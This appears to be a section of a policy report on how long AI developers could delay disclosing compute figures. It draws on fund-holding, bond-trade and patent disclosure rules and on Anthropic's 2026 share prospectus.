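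Vanguard, one of the biggest fund companies, stopped publishing how much money was flowing into its funds. Outsiders had apparently been combining that current figure with an old list of the funds' holdings to predict what Vanguard would buy next, and buying it first. The old list was of little use to them without the current figure.

### Why managers wait for the deadline

Christoffersen and colleagues measured how long institutions took to submit Form 13F filings from 1999 to 2012. The average was 37 days. About 5% filed within two weeks, which shows that fast reporting is feasible, and 30% took 45 days or longer. Half of all filings were submitted by day 43, and 83% by day 45.

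Filing delays grew longer even as technology improved, which suggests that the work of preparing a report does not explain them. In the years up to 2006, 47% of filings had arrived by day 43, compared with 42% afterwards. Over the whole period, the share of hedge funds that waited at least 45 days rose from around 30% to around 60%, while the share of other institutions that did so stayed at about 25%. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and rely heavily on their own trading strategies, have more reason to wait. A maximum lag for AI developers might likewise become the normal lag, at least for the developers with the most to hide.

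Christoffersen and colleagues compared each institution's trades in one quarter with its trades in the next to find out what managers feared. If copycats or front-runners push up a share's price, a fund that plans to keep buying it is worse off, while a fund that plans to sell it is better off because it can sell to them. Managers who worried about copycats or front-runners should have filed later when they were about to keep trading in the same direction, but they did not.

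Institutions filed later after large inflows of money and later still after large outflows. This effect appeared among index trackers and other passive investors, whose trades are the easiest to predict. When clients withdraw money, a fund has to sell shares it already owns, and anyone with a list of those shares can guess which ones it will sell. A front-runner can use that information to trade ahead of the fund, but a copycat has no reason to imitate a forced sale. The results therefore suggest that managers delay because they fear front-running, and offer no support for fear of copying as a reason.

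Hedge funds and other active managers also filed later after buying more shares in a company that was about to hold a vote. The companies behind the 2013 petition had complained of this, but the effect was small.

All of this is evidence about what managers fear. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier filing would not necessarily have led to front-running, so they do not estimate how much money the 45-day delay saves.

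### Holdings hidden for longer than 45 days

An institution can ask the SEC to keep particular holdings confidential past the deadline, usually for up to a year. It must describe its strategy position by position and explain how disclosure would harm it. If the SEC refuses, the institution has six business days to disclose the holdings. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, examines 1,554 of these late disclosures from 232 institutions for 1999 to 2007, excluding irregular cases. Hedge funds made up about 30% of institutions that filed Form 13F but accounted for 56% of the confidential filings. When a hedge fund asked for confidentiality, it hid about a third of its portfolio's value on average.

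After adjustment for risk, the hidden holdings earned 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points more over the following 12 months than the holdings the same kind of fund disclosed on time. Hedge funds also traded about three times as much in the hidden shares as in the disclosed ones, and took almost three times as long to finish buying them. A 45-day disclosure lag would often have ended while the fund was still buying the hidden shares.

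Managers presumably hid the shares they expected to do best, so the higher return does not measure the value of confidentiality. The SEC's refusals offer a better test. The share price rose by about 1% when a refusal forced a fund to reveal a position within 180 days, but there was no significant reaction when funds revealed positions of the same age without a refusal. The forced disclosures evidently gave the market new information, and a fund that still wanted to buy would have had to pay the higher price, though the shares it already owned were also worth more.

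Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, is the best-known user of the exemption. In November 2011 it revealed that it had bought $10.7 billion of IBM shares, after keeping the purchases confidential for two quarters. Confidentiality can also mislead investors. In August 1997 Berkshire's public form omitted its well-known 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo because the stake was in a confidential filing. Investors concluded that Buffett had sold, and the bank's shares fell 5.8% in an hour. The SEC tightened its conditions for confidentiality the following year.

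Requesting confidential treatment delays disclosure even when the SEC refuses the request. In August 2007 the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw filed a blank form and asked to keep its whole portfolio confidential, arguing that copycats and front-runners were exploiting its filings. The SEC refused in October, and ten days later the firm published 3,991 positions worth $79 billion, about two and a half months later than the normal lag. Agarwal and colleagues found that the SEC refused 17.4% of requests in their initial sample, usually after two to twelve months. Refused requests ended up with about as much delay as the others.

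### Bond prices at once, exact sizes later

Within a few years, the US corporate bond market went from almost no publication of trades to nearly immediate publication. Investors mostly buy bonds from dealers rather than on an exchange, and before July 2002 they could seldom see what other investors had paid. Dealers then had to report their trades to a new system called TRACE. Their self-regulatory body, now called FINRA, first published trades in the largest and safest bonds, and by early 2005 it had extended publication to nearly all corporate bonds. It also cut the time allowed for reporting a trade from 75 minutes to 15.

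Bond trades were made public in phases, so economists could compare bonds whose trades were already public with bonds whose trades were still private. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, in a 2006 paper on insurance companies' bond trades, found that trading costs fell sharply for bonds in the system and by less for other bonds. Much of an investor's trading cost is a dealer's income, so disclosure did hurt the dealers whose trades were disclosed. But part of that income had depended on customers not knowing the going price, and one purpose of the reform was to let them know it.

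Dealers' stronger objection was about large trades. A dealer who buys a big block of bonds has to resell it, and if everyone can see the purchase, buyers can wait for the dealer to lower the price. A dealer who expects this may refuse to buy the block. In a 2013 study of the phases, Asquith, Covert and Pathak found that prices for the same bond became more uniform but trading declined in some groups of bonds, especially riskier ones. The decline is consistent with dealers becoming less willing to hold bonds, but does not prove it.

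TRACE deals with this problem by delaying publication of the exact size of large trades. It publishes the price promptly but gives the size only as more than $5 million, or more than $1 million for riskier bonds. The exact size was originally published after 18 months, and later after six. By then the dealer has normally had time to resell the bonds, so publishing the size is unlikely to do harm by revealing unsold stock.

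### Patent applications after 18 months

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a specialist to make it. Until 2000, the US patent office published applications only after granting the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, and never published failed ones. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required publication 18 months after filing for most applications filed from 29 November 2000. Inventors could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad. Many feared the change, including 26 Nobel laureates who signed a letter warning the Senate that it would harm inventors.

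Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. Unless otherwise noted, the figures that follow are from Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), a working paper that describes the method in detail. The economists compared 316,563 US patents with their European "twins", the applications that the same inventors had filed in Europe for the same inventions. The European office had always published after 18 months, so the law affected only the American patents. If these began to attract more citations than their twins after the law, the difference is probably due to earlier publication, since the quality of the invention is the same for both.

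Over the ten years after disclosure, later patents cited the American twins 14.7% more than they would have without the law. The time until the first few citations fell by 25–29%. Part of this fall is almost automatic, because Hegde and colleagues count the time from the date of application and nobody can cite a patent before seeing it. The count of citations avoids this problem because it starts on the date of disclosure. It showed a slight fall in the first three years and a gain of 5.7% after five.

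To look for duplicated research, Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent's technical classifications overlapped with those of patents that other inventors filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. The overlap grew by about 12% for moderately similar pairs but shrank by 2.1% for the most similar pairs, those at the 95th percentile. Inventors were apparently drawing more on each other's work while avoiding close repetition. The 2.1% drop is modest, but general growth in shared knowledge would make all pairs more similar and could hide part of the drop.

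The inventors who disclosed earlier do not seem to have lost much on average. In the published study, listed companies whose patents had faced delays one standard deviation longer raised their R&D by 4% after the law. That difference in exposure was equivalent to about 16 months of earlier publication, according to the working paper. If losing secrecy had made research less worthwhile, these more exposed companies should have cut their R&D. Only 8.6% of successful applicants opted out, although the figure reached 25% in some technical fields. In a CEPR column, Hegde and colleagues have since used their findings to challenge a bill in Congress that would restrict publication before a patent is granted.

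Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024) argue in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* that early publication can even benefit inventors, because it establishes sooner who was first and so makes it easier to profit from the invention. The 1999 law also entitled inventors, once they had their patent, to claim reasonable royalties from anyone who had used the invention since its publication. These protections make it hard to attribute the lack of harm to the 18 months of secrecy, since an inventor with a claim to royalties risks less by publishing early than one with no legal protection.

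### How far the evidence applies to compute

An investor can copy a disclosed portfolio in a day, but a laboratory that learns a competitor has two gigawatts of capacity still has to find the chips, electricity and buildings to match it, or rent them. This limits both the harm from immediate disclosure and the protection from a short delay. If a rival needs two years to respond, a 45-day delay in disclosure adds only about 6% to that time. The copycat results are weak evidence that short delays offer little protection. Even a copier that could act at once lost little by waiting two months, but that may be because the portfolios contained little worth copying.

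Front-running is a closer parallel. Outsiders can raise the price if they know what shares a fund still has to buy, or what chips or power a developer is still negotiating for. A disclosure lag protects the buyer only if it lasts longer than the purchase. Frank and colleagues report that some people in the debate about mutual funds argued that a 60-day lag was ample, because a fund could complete most trades within ten days without moving the price much. A large compute contract can take much longer. If a developer starts looking for 500 megawatts in January and signs in September, a report on its first-quarter plans, published with a 45-day lag, would come out in mid-May, about four months before the signing.

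That is a reason to allow more time for disclosing unfinished purchases, but not to delay every figure by a year, since suppliers can infer little about a developer's remaining needs from its existing capacity. TRACE and the fund companies both separated the sensitive part of a disclosure from the rest. A developer could similarly report its running capacity promptly and leave out purchases under negotiation until it had signed the contracts.

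Form 13F also illustrates the risk of letting disclosers request exemptions. Hedge funds asked to hide the holdings that turned out to be the most informative, and they gained months of extra delay even when the regulator refused. AI developers would have the same incentive. If they could withhold any figure while a regulator considered their request, the important figures might come out later than the routine ones.

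Public TRACE data omit dealers' names, so a competitor sees the price of a bond trade without knowing whose position it reveals. AI developers would lack this protection. Only a handful of them sign compute contracts worth billions of dollars, so removing the name from a contract would do little to hide who signed it. Published prices could still help developers that are overpaying, as they helped bond investors, at the suppliers' expense.

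The patent evidence is the hardest to apply to compute, because a patent application reveals a method and a compute total does not. Publishing a total would not spare anyone a duplicated experiment, so developers and the public could not expect the gains that Hegde and colleagues found. A total would also reveal less than a patent application. A detailed list of research projects and the compute each used would be more like a patent application, since it would show rivals which lines of work a developer considered promising. But the developer would have no right to royalties if a rival copied its choice of research, so inventors' tolerance of publication after 18 months does not show that developers could tolerate it.

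## Company filings with securities regulators: the Anthropic prospectus

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 is the fullest case so far of a frontier developer publishing its spending on a timetable set by law. Over six months, Anthropic first kept its figures confidential, though some leaked to the press. It then published others four months after the period they described, and left its largest number blank for another week. Because securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, it gives outsiders many of the compute figures they want, but only those that matter to investors.

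### How a company goes public in the United States

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must register them with the SEC on Form S-1. Most of the form is a prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks. Since 2017 the SEC's staff have allowed companies of any size to submit a draft confidentially. The staff send comments on the draft, such as requests to explain an accounting policy or describe contracts in more detail, and the company answers with amended drafts.

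The company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of meetings at which it promotes the shares to investors. The published version can still have gaps. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its information "is not complete and may be changed". The company fills the gaps and adds a price range in further amendments, and it cannot sell shares until the registration takes effect. The SEC releases its staff's comments and the company's replies at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so Anthropic's will be released in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

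The accounts must also be recent enough when the registration takes effect. Under the SEC's Rule 3-12, half-year accounts go stale after about 135 days. According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), Anthropic's accounts to 30 June would have gone stale on 13 November. A listed company that reports quarterly with a 45-day lag has figures about as old just before its next report, so buyers in a new offering never have to rely on much older accounts.

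### Anthropic's timetable

| Date in 2026 | Event | End of the newest published accounts | Age of those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits its first confidential draft | None published | – |
| 29 September | Reuters reports figures from a leaked draft | None published | – |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | 30 June | 118 days |
| 2 November | First public amendment | 30 September | 33 days |
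| 10 November | Second amendment, with a price range | 30 September | 41 days |
| 19 November | Trading begins | 30 September | 50 days |

Anthropic filed publicly 147 days after the first draft. It announced its price range 15 days after the public filing, so it seems to have filed publicly about as late as the rule allowed for the listing date it wanted.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment of 2 November showed an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, although revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches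 employees' donations.

Compute spending had grown just as abruptly, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to about $9.9 billion in the third. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), and the third-quarter figure is that total minus the $8.95 billion spent in the first half. Someone who read the S-1 on 26 October and took its latest quarter as current would have thought that Anthropic had just become profitable, and would have underestimated its compute spending by more than 40%.

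The missing quarter made some readers suspect that Anthropic was hiding bad news. The National Law Review considered this unlikely, because the company had left labelled blanks for the September figures when it could have drawn less attention by ending the tables at June. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was not equipped to prepare full third-quarter results to the standard of a prospectus within 26 days, and the company ended up taking 33. The quarter did contain a loss, but because of a fixed limit on the age of accounts, Anthropic could not have listed in the second half of November without publishing it. Such a limit gives companies less room to wait for a better quarter.

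### Leaks and suppliers' filings

Details of Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus leaked before the public filing. On 29 September, 120 days after the first submission, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026) reported how much Anthropic had promised individual suppliers and which contracts it could cancel. The Wall Street Journal then obtained a newer draft, and Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, less than 1% below the official figure. Competitors could read some of the most useful details about four weeks before Anthropic published them. Most of the public had only press summaries, without the notes that explain what each amount includes.

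Some of Anthropic's figures had already become public through its suppliers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX, which went public in June, included in its prospectus an agreement to provide Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The larger deals with Google and Amazon were harder to find because each supplier included its deal in a much bigger total. Google's was part of a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that delays its own report can still have its spending revealed if a listed supplier is small enough for one customer to stand out in its accounts.

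The SEC's staff did not get every figure early either. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public S-1. The table's headings changed from property leases, equipment leases and purchase commitments to operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments, so Anthropic was apparently still deciding how to classify its obligations. The staff could have added up the individual contracts described elsewhere in the drafts or asked for the total privately.

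### Why the totals ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion

At least six different totals for Anthropic's future spending appeared between late September and mid-November. Anthropic signed new contracts during those weeks, but much of the difference comes from what each total includes.

Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion is the sum of the amounts it reported for six suppliers. Anthropic owed $161.2 billion in equipment rent to Broadcom, which makes chips with Google. It had also promised at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. These four amounts total about $414 billion, matching the 80% that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel on 90 days' notice, and an expected $20 billion for chips from AMD. "At least"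 was therefore misleading, because a fifth of the total was optional or uncertain.

Tom's Hardware added up the deals described in the public S-1 and reached $782–807 billion. About $139 billion of the increase over Reuters' total came from two more suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, and from larger amounts for SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. The other $125–150 billion was Anthropic's estimate of what it would pay for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, which had no fixed price. Without that estimate, the total is $657 billion, so a journalist could honestly have reported either "over $600 billion" or "about $800 billion" from the same document.

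Two other totals were based on narrower sets of contracts. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion, quoted by Mowshowitz, covered cloud agreements over seven to ten years. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported Fortune's higher figure of up to $567 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) explains that Fortune added the same $125–150 billion estimate to $417 billion of agreements. It dates those agreements to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's figure of about $55 billion in minimum purchase commitments at that time.

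On 2 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases with fixed dollar amounts at $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after 30 September. Nearly all of this was for compute and infrastructure. The total excluded $150–175 billion of possible payments under deals without a fixed amount. On 10 November Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* (2026), the company expected to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

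| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion (Reuters) | 29 September | Six suppliers, including cancellable capacity and chips without a fixed price |
| Around $450 billion (Wall Street Journal) | October | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
| $542–567 billion (Forlini) | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements plus an estimate for chips due in 2028–2031 |
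| $782–807 billion (Tom's Hardware) | After 26 October | All deals with stated amounts in the S-1, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion (Anthropic) | 2 November | All fixed purchases and leases, named or not |
| $900.9 billion (Anthropic) | 10 November | The same, updated |

The official total was much larger than outsiders could have worked out from the named deals. Tom's Hardware's list comes to $637 billion, excluding the AMD deal and the estimate for later chips, neither of which has a fixed price. Anthropic's total a week later was $258 billion higher. A little of the gap comes from Google's commitment, which rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion during the week. Long leases on data centres probably account for much of the rest, because the named deals all end by 2036 and Anthropic's commitments continue until 2045. The total was left blank for only a week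 after the public filing, but during that week even people who had read every contract description would have missed more than a quarter of it.

Even the completed table could mislead a hurried reader. It lists obligations of $320.0 billion, including $313.8 billion in purchase commitments, while the stated total is $895.4 billion. The larger figure includes contracts signed after 30 September and leases that had not yet begun, which the table presumably leaves out.

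A prospectus can also disclose purchase commitments that are only days old, even when its accounts are months old. The accounts in Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October were 118 days old, but the filing also described deals with SpaceX that Anthropic had signed as recently as October. This matters because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of the year.

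### What the accounts revealed about compute

The accounts gave outsiders their first official view of how a frontier developer's compute spending is divided between serving customers and other uses. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. It divided Anthropic's entire cost of revenue by its compute spending, so the true share is lower if the cost of revenue includes anything other than compute.

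The filing did not break down the combined amount that went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not explain how it allocates capacity between training, research and customers. Readers cannot tell how much went on one large training run, failed experiments, safety research or engineers using Claude to write code.

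Anthropic also did not give chip counts, gigawatts or percentages for the four families of chips it uses. The dollar figures are a poor substitute because short-term compute, which made up about half of the third-quarter bill, costs more for the same capacity. The 76% rise in spending over the second quarter therefore does not mean that Anthropic had 76% more compute. Calculating the increase in compute would require the short-term price, which Anthropic did not give.

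Competitors and suppliers learned things they could use in a negotiation. They now know that Anthropic ran short of contracted capacity in the summer and paid a premium to make up the difference, and that either side can cancel the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027. That deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, so a rival looking for Nvidia chips knows roughly when SpaceX might have a very large block of them available.

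Securities law required prompt disclosure of cancellation dates and urgent needs because they affect the risk to shareholders. This information loses its commercial value within months, so a short delay would protect it well. The number of chips Anthropic holds is less dangerous to reveal, but the rules did not require the company to disclose it. A disclosure scheme designed for AI would have reason to require the chip count promptly and allow a delay for cancellation dates and urgent needs.

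### Redacted contracts

A company must also file its important contracts as exhibits to the registration statement, and these can reveal more than the prospectus. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from them that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%. Up to $42 billion of the rent on one group of leases can take the form of notes, which are loans that the holder can convert into shares. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. Other developers negotiating with Broadcom can now ask for terms at least as good.

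Companies can redact some terms from the contracts they file. Until 2019 they had to apply to the SEC for permission and explain how publication would harm them. The SEC granted confidentiality for a fixed period, generally no longer than ten years. Since 2019 a company has been able to redact a term without applying first, as long as the term is not material, that is, not important to a reasonable investor. At first the company also had to believe that publication would probably cause competitive harm. The SEC later relaxed this second condition, so the company now only has to treat the information as private. The company must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask to see the full contract.

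The older system was a kind of delayed disclosure because confidentiality had an end date, though a company could ask for an extension. Under the newer rule, a redaction has no end date. Prices per chip-hour are an obvious candidate for redaction, because a company can argue that investors need a contract's total cost but not its unit price. It could hardly argue that investors don't need to know about $895.4 billion of obligations. The blank in Anthropic's October prospectus was a placeholder in an unfinished document, and the company had to fill it before selling shares.

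Robert Verrecchia, whose model of proprietary cost appeared earlier, studied the older system with Joseph Weber in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006). They found that companies facing more competition were more likely to redact their contracts, as expected if they feared that rivals would use the information. Shares of companies that redacted were also harder to trade without moving the price, because investors worried about trading with someone who knew more than they did. In a 2016 study of companies going public, Boone, Floros and Johnson found that nearly 40% redacted something and that these companies sold their shares at a larger discount to the first-day closing price.

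These findings make it less likely that companies redact only to hide bad news, because redacting costs them money and is most common where competitors pose the greatest threat. The findings do not show how much harm the redactions prevented. Companies with complicated or risky businesses may both redact more and have shares that are harder to value.

### Reporting after the listing

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, above its range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading.

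A listed US company reports on each of the first three quarters of its financial year and then publishes an annual report, with no separate report for the fourth quarter. Anthropic registered as a "non-accelerated filer", the usual status for a newly listed company, which normally allows 45 days for each quarterly report and 90 days for the annual one. Its next full accounts are therefore due by 31 March 2027, when its September figures will be 182 days old. The gap will probably be shorter, because large companies usually announce their results some weeks before the deadline. After its first full year as a listed company, Anthropic should face the limits for large companies, which are 40 days for quarterly reports and 60 days for annual ones.

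The company must report important events much sooner, on Form 8-K within four business days. These include signing a material contract outside the ordinary course of business, and a contract on which the whole business depends can count as one. A compute deal the size of Anthropic's agreement with Google would probably qualify. The company must name the other party and summarise the main terms, but it can wait until its next periodic report to file the contract itself.

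The four-day rule requires almost immediate reporting, but the duty begins only when the company signs. A developer still looking for 500 megawatts does not have to say so, which protects it when suppliers could do it the most harm. By the time the purchase is disclosed, its price is already settled. Suppliers can still use the information in the next negotiation, and a developer that buys capacity every few months will always have another negotiation ahead.

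In September 2025 President Trump called for US companies to report half-yearly instead of quarterly, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would propose a rule to allow it. Supporters argue that quarterly reports are expensive and encourage managers to think about the next three months. With a 45-day lag, an AI developer's newest accounts would be up to about 229 days old before the next ones appeared, compared with 136 under quarterly reporting. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill roughly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Under half-yearly reporting, Anthropic would not have had to report on the third quarter until its annual accounts, and its switch from profit to loss would not have been visible in a six-month total.

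### OpenAI and the owners of other laboratories

OpenAI has also submitted a draft prospectus confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware, but it has put off its listing until 2027. A confidential draft does not expire, so OpenAI can keep its accounts private for as long as it waits, and it never has to publish them if it abandons the listing. Meanwhile, it can study Anthropic's costs, suppliers and cancellation terms without revealing its own. When disclosure depends on a company's decision to sell shares, the first developer to list gives its private rival a competitive advantage.

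Microsoft's accounts still give outsiders some information about OpenAI's finances, because Microsoft owns a large stake and has to include its share of OpenAI's losses. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that these losses had reduced its quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Its stake was about 27%, so analysts inferred that OpenAI had lost more than $11 billion in three months. This is a rough estimate of the total loss and doesn't include any information about the compute behind it.

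Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that have reported every quarter for years. These companies' reports are as prompt as Anthropic's will be but less informative about AI. Alphabet combines the cost of developing its general AI models with other shared expenses. Meta reports results for its apps and its virtual-reality division, neither of which corresponds to its AI laboratory. The capital spending figures don't isolate the laboratories either, because the laboratories share data centres with the companies' other businesses. Faster reporting would not show what DeepMind spends unless Alphabet also reported the laboratory separately.

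Proposals to make large private companies report like listed ones predate the current AI companies. The Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act, a bill Senator Jack Reed introduced in 2022, would have required this of companies worth more than about $700 million, however many shareholders they had, but Congress did not pass it. By May 2026, Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026) but had not yet published any accounts.

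A threshold based on value would put OpenAI and Anthropic on the same timetable and remove the advantage OpenAI gets from staying private. Opponents of such rules reply that companies stay private partly to avoid the cost of reporting and the pressure of public scrutiny, and that investors rich enough to buy private shares can demand the figures themselves. The second argument is persuasive for investors, who did receive OpenAI's spending plans, but not for researchers or the public, who have no contract that would let them demand figures. The usual securities reports also wouldn't include chip counts, power use or a breakdown of research compute, so a legislature that wanted these figures would have to require them specifically.

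## What a delay conceals

The third premise of the argument for delay is that a figure loses its value to rivals faster than to the public. Many public uses don't require current figures. An economist studying the industry's growth can wait a year for a total, and so can a legislator drafting a law that will take two years to pass. Other uses depend on knowing what a developer is doing now, and for these a lag can hide the current level of a quantity, a change in its direction, a short surge, or an event that needed a response while it was happening.

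### The current level and changes of direction

Delayed disclosure harms the public least when it hides the current level of compute or spending, because regulators and researchers can extrapolate from old figures, just as rivals can. Those estimates become unreliable if the trend has changed since the figures were recorded.

Suppose that halfway through a quarter, a developer permanently raises the share of its compute used for research to make its models more capable from 50% to 60%. It reports quarterly averages 45 days after each quarter ends. The first report to include the change comes out about 91 days after it and gives 55%, since half the quarter came before the change. Readers could easily take this for an ordinary fluctuation. The full 60% appears in the next report, 182 days after the change, and a cautious reader would wait for a third report before concluding that the change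 had lasted.

Without the lag, the first two reports would come out after about 46 and 137 days. Most of the wait for the full figure therefore comes from the reporting interval and the averaging, and removing the lag would shorten it by only 45 days.

### A six-week surge

Now suppose the developer raises capability research from 50% to 80% of its compute for six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, perhaps to finish a model before a competitor does, and then returns to 50%. If its total compute stays constant, the average for the quarter is

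(7 × 50% + 6 × 80%) / 13 ≈ 64%.

Capability research received as much compute in those six weeks as it would normally receive in nearly ten. The published figure shows a rise of 14 percentage points, less than half the real rise of 30.

Many other histories would also produce 64%. The developer could have stayed at 64% all quarter, or put everything into capability research for three and a half weeks. It could also have moved permanently to 80% six weeks before the quarter ended. The last possibility would worry outsiders most because the higher spending would be continuing, and they could not rule it out until the next report three months later.

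With a 45-day lag, a quarterly report comes out 45 days after a six-week surge ends if the surge came at the end of the quarter, and 94 days after if it came at the start. In either case, anyone who wants to ask whether safety testing is keeping up with the surge can do so only after it is over.

The lag and the averaging need different remedies. If the developer published all thirteen weekly figures after the same 45 days, readers would learn the size and dates of the surge, though late. If it published the quarterly average on the last day of the quarter, they would learn the 64% figure promptly but still not know about the surge. A rule that sets only a maximum lag would still let developers publish only an average.

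### Choosing the reference period

A developer that can choose its own reference period has even more freedom. The table shows the shares it could publish if the six-week surge were the only one that year.

| Reference period | Published share for capability research |
|---|---|
| A week outside the surge | 50% |
| The whole year | 53% |
| The half-year containing the surge | 57% |
| Either of two quarters with three weeks of the surge in each | 57% |
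| The quarter containing the whole surge | 64% |
| A week during the surge | 80% |

Every figure in the table is accurate, but a developer that wanted to look restrained could publish 50%, and one that wanted to impress investors with its research effort could publish 80%. Staff could also mislead readers unintentionally by choosing a "typical" week, which leaves out the unusual weeks that outsiders most want to know about. Readers cannot tell from a single week, like the one in July that Anthropic chose for its safety share, whether the weeks around it were similar.

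A lag makes selective reporting easier. A developer that may publish any week from the past 45 days can look at six complete weeks before deciding which to describe. Random checks would only partly solve the problem, since an auditor who picked one week at random from the quarter would have a 6 in 13 chance of landing in a six-week surge. A stronger rule would fix the reporting periods in advance and leave no gaps between them. The developer could still time a surge to straddle two periods so that it looked smaller, but could not leave it out.

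### Events that need a response at the time

Some information is useful only while someone can act on it. Suppose outside experts would want a developer to improve its monitoring before a large training run. If the run takes 90 days and starts on 1 July, it ends on 28 September. A quarterly report with a 45-day lag comes out on 14 November, nearly seven weeks after the run ends, when the developer may already be selling the model. Even with no lag, the report would come out on 30 September, two days after the run ends. Outsiders could respond in time only if the developer had to announce the run when it started, as a listed company must report a major contract within four business days.

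Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised a similar difficulty. It covered the models the company had on 15 July, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR assessed that part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered.

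Anthropic's staff had the figures in July and could respond to them, but the delay left legislators and other outsiders dependent on Anthropic's judgement of whether its models had crossed the threshold.

### Lags and the pace of AI progress

A disclosure delay that suits a slow-moving industry may be too long for a fast-moving one. METR's time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but noted that it might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months.

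| Age of a figure | Growth in task length since then, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 136 days | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |

At the faster rate, the best models can now manage tasks twice as long as they could when a four-month-old figure was current. Compute grows more slowly, and a developer whose capacity triples every year adds about 44% in four months. The amount a developer can do with its compute grows faster than the compute itself, because the models that help its researchers have also improved. Half of its chips may support much more research now than half of them did four months ago, though nobody can calculate how much more from task length alone. The test tasks are also clearer and easier to grade than most research.

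Progress is also uneven. A forum analysis titled *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimated that the time horizon rose from about 12 hours to 87, or 2.86 doublings, in the two months between the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and the announcement of Mythos Preview. At one doubling every four months, that increase would have taken over eleven months. The 87-hour figure is extrapolated from scores on another index, so it is weak evidence of what Mythos could do. If it is even roughly right, a 45-day lag could hide anywhere from very little progress to most of a year's progress at the normal rate, depending on when it fell.

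How much this matters depends on how quickly anyone could respond. A four-month lag adds about a sixth to the two years a legislature might need to pass a law, but it would be nearly all of the wait for an evaluator who could demand an explanation within a week. The doubling time therefore cannot determine how long a lag should be, though it is a good reason not to copy the lags used for fund holdings or patents.

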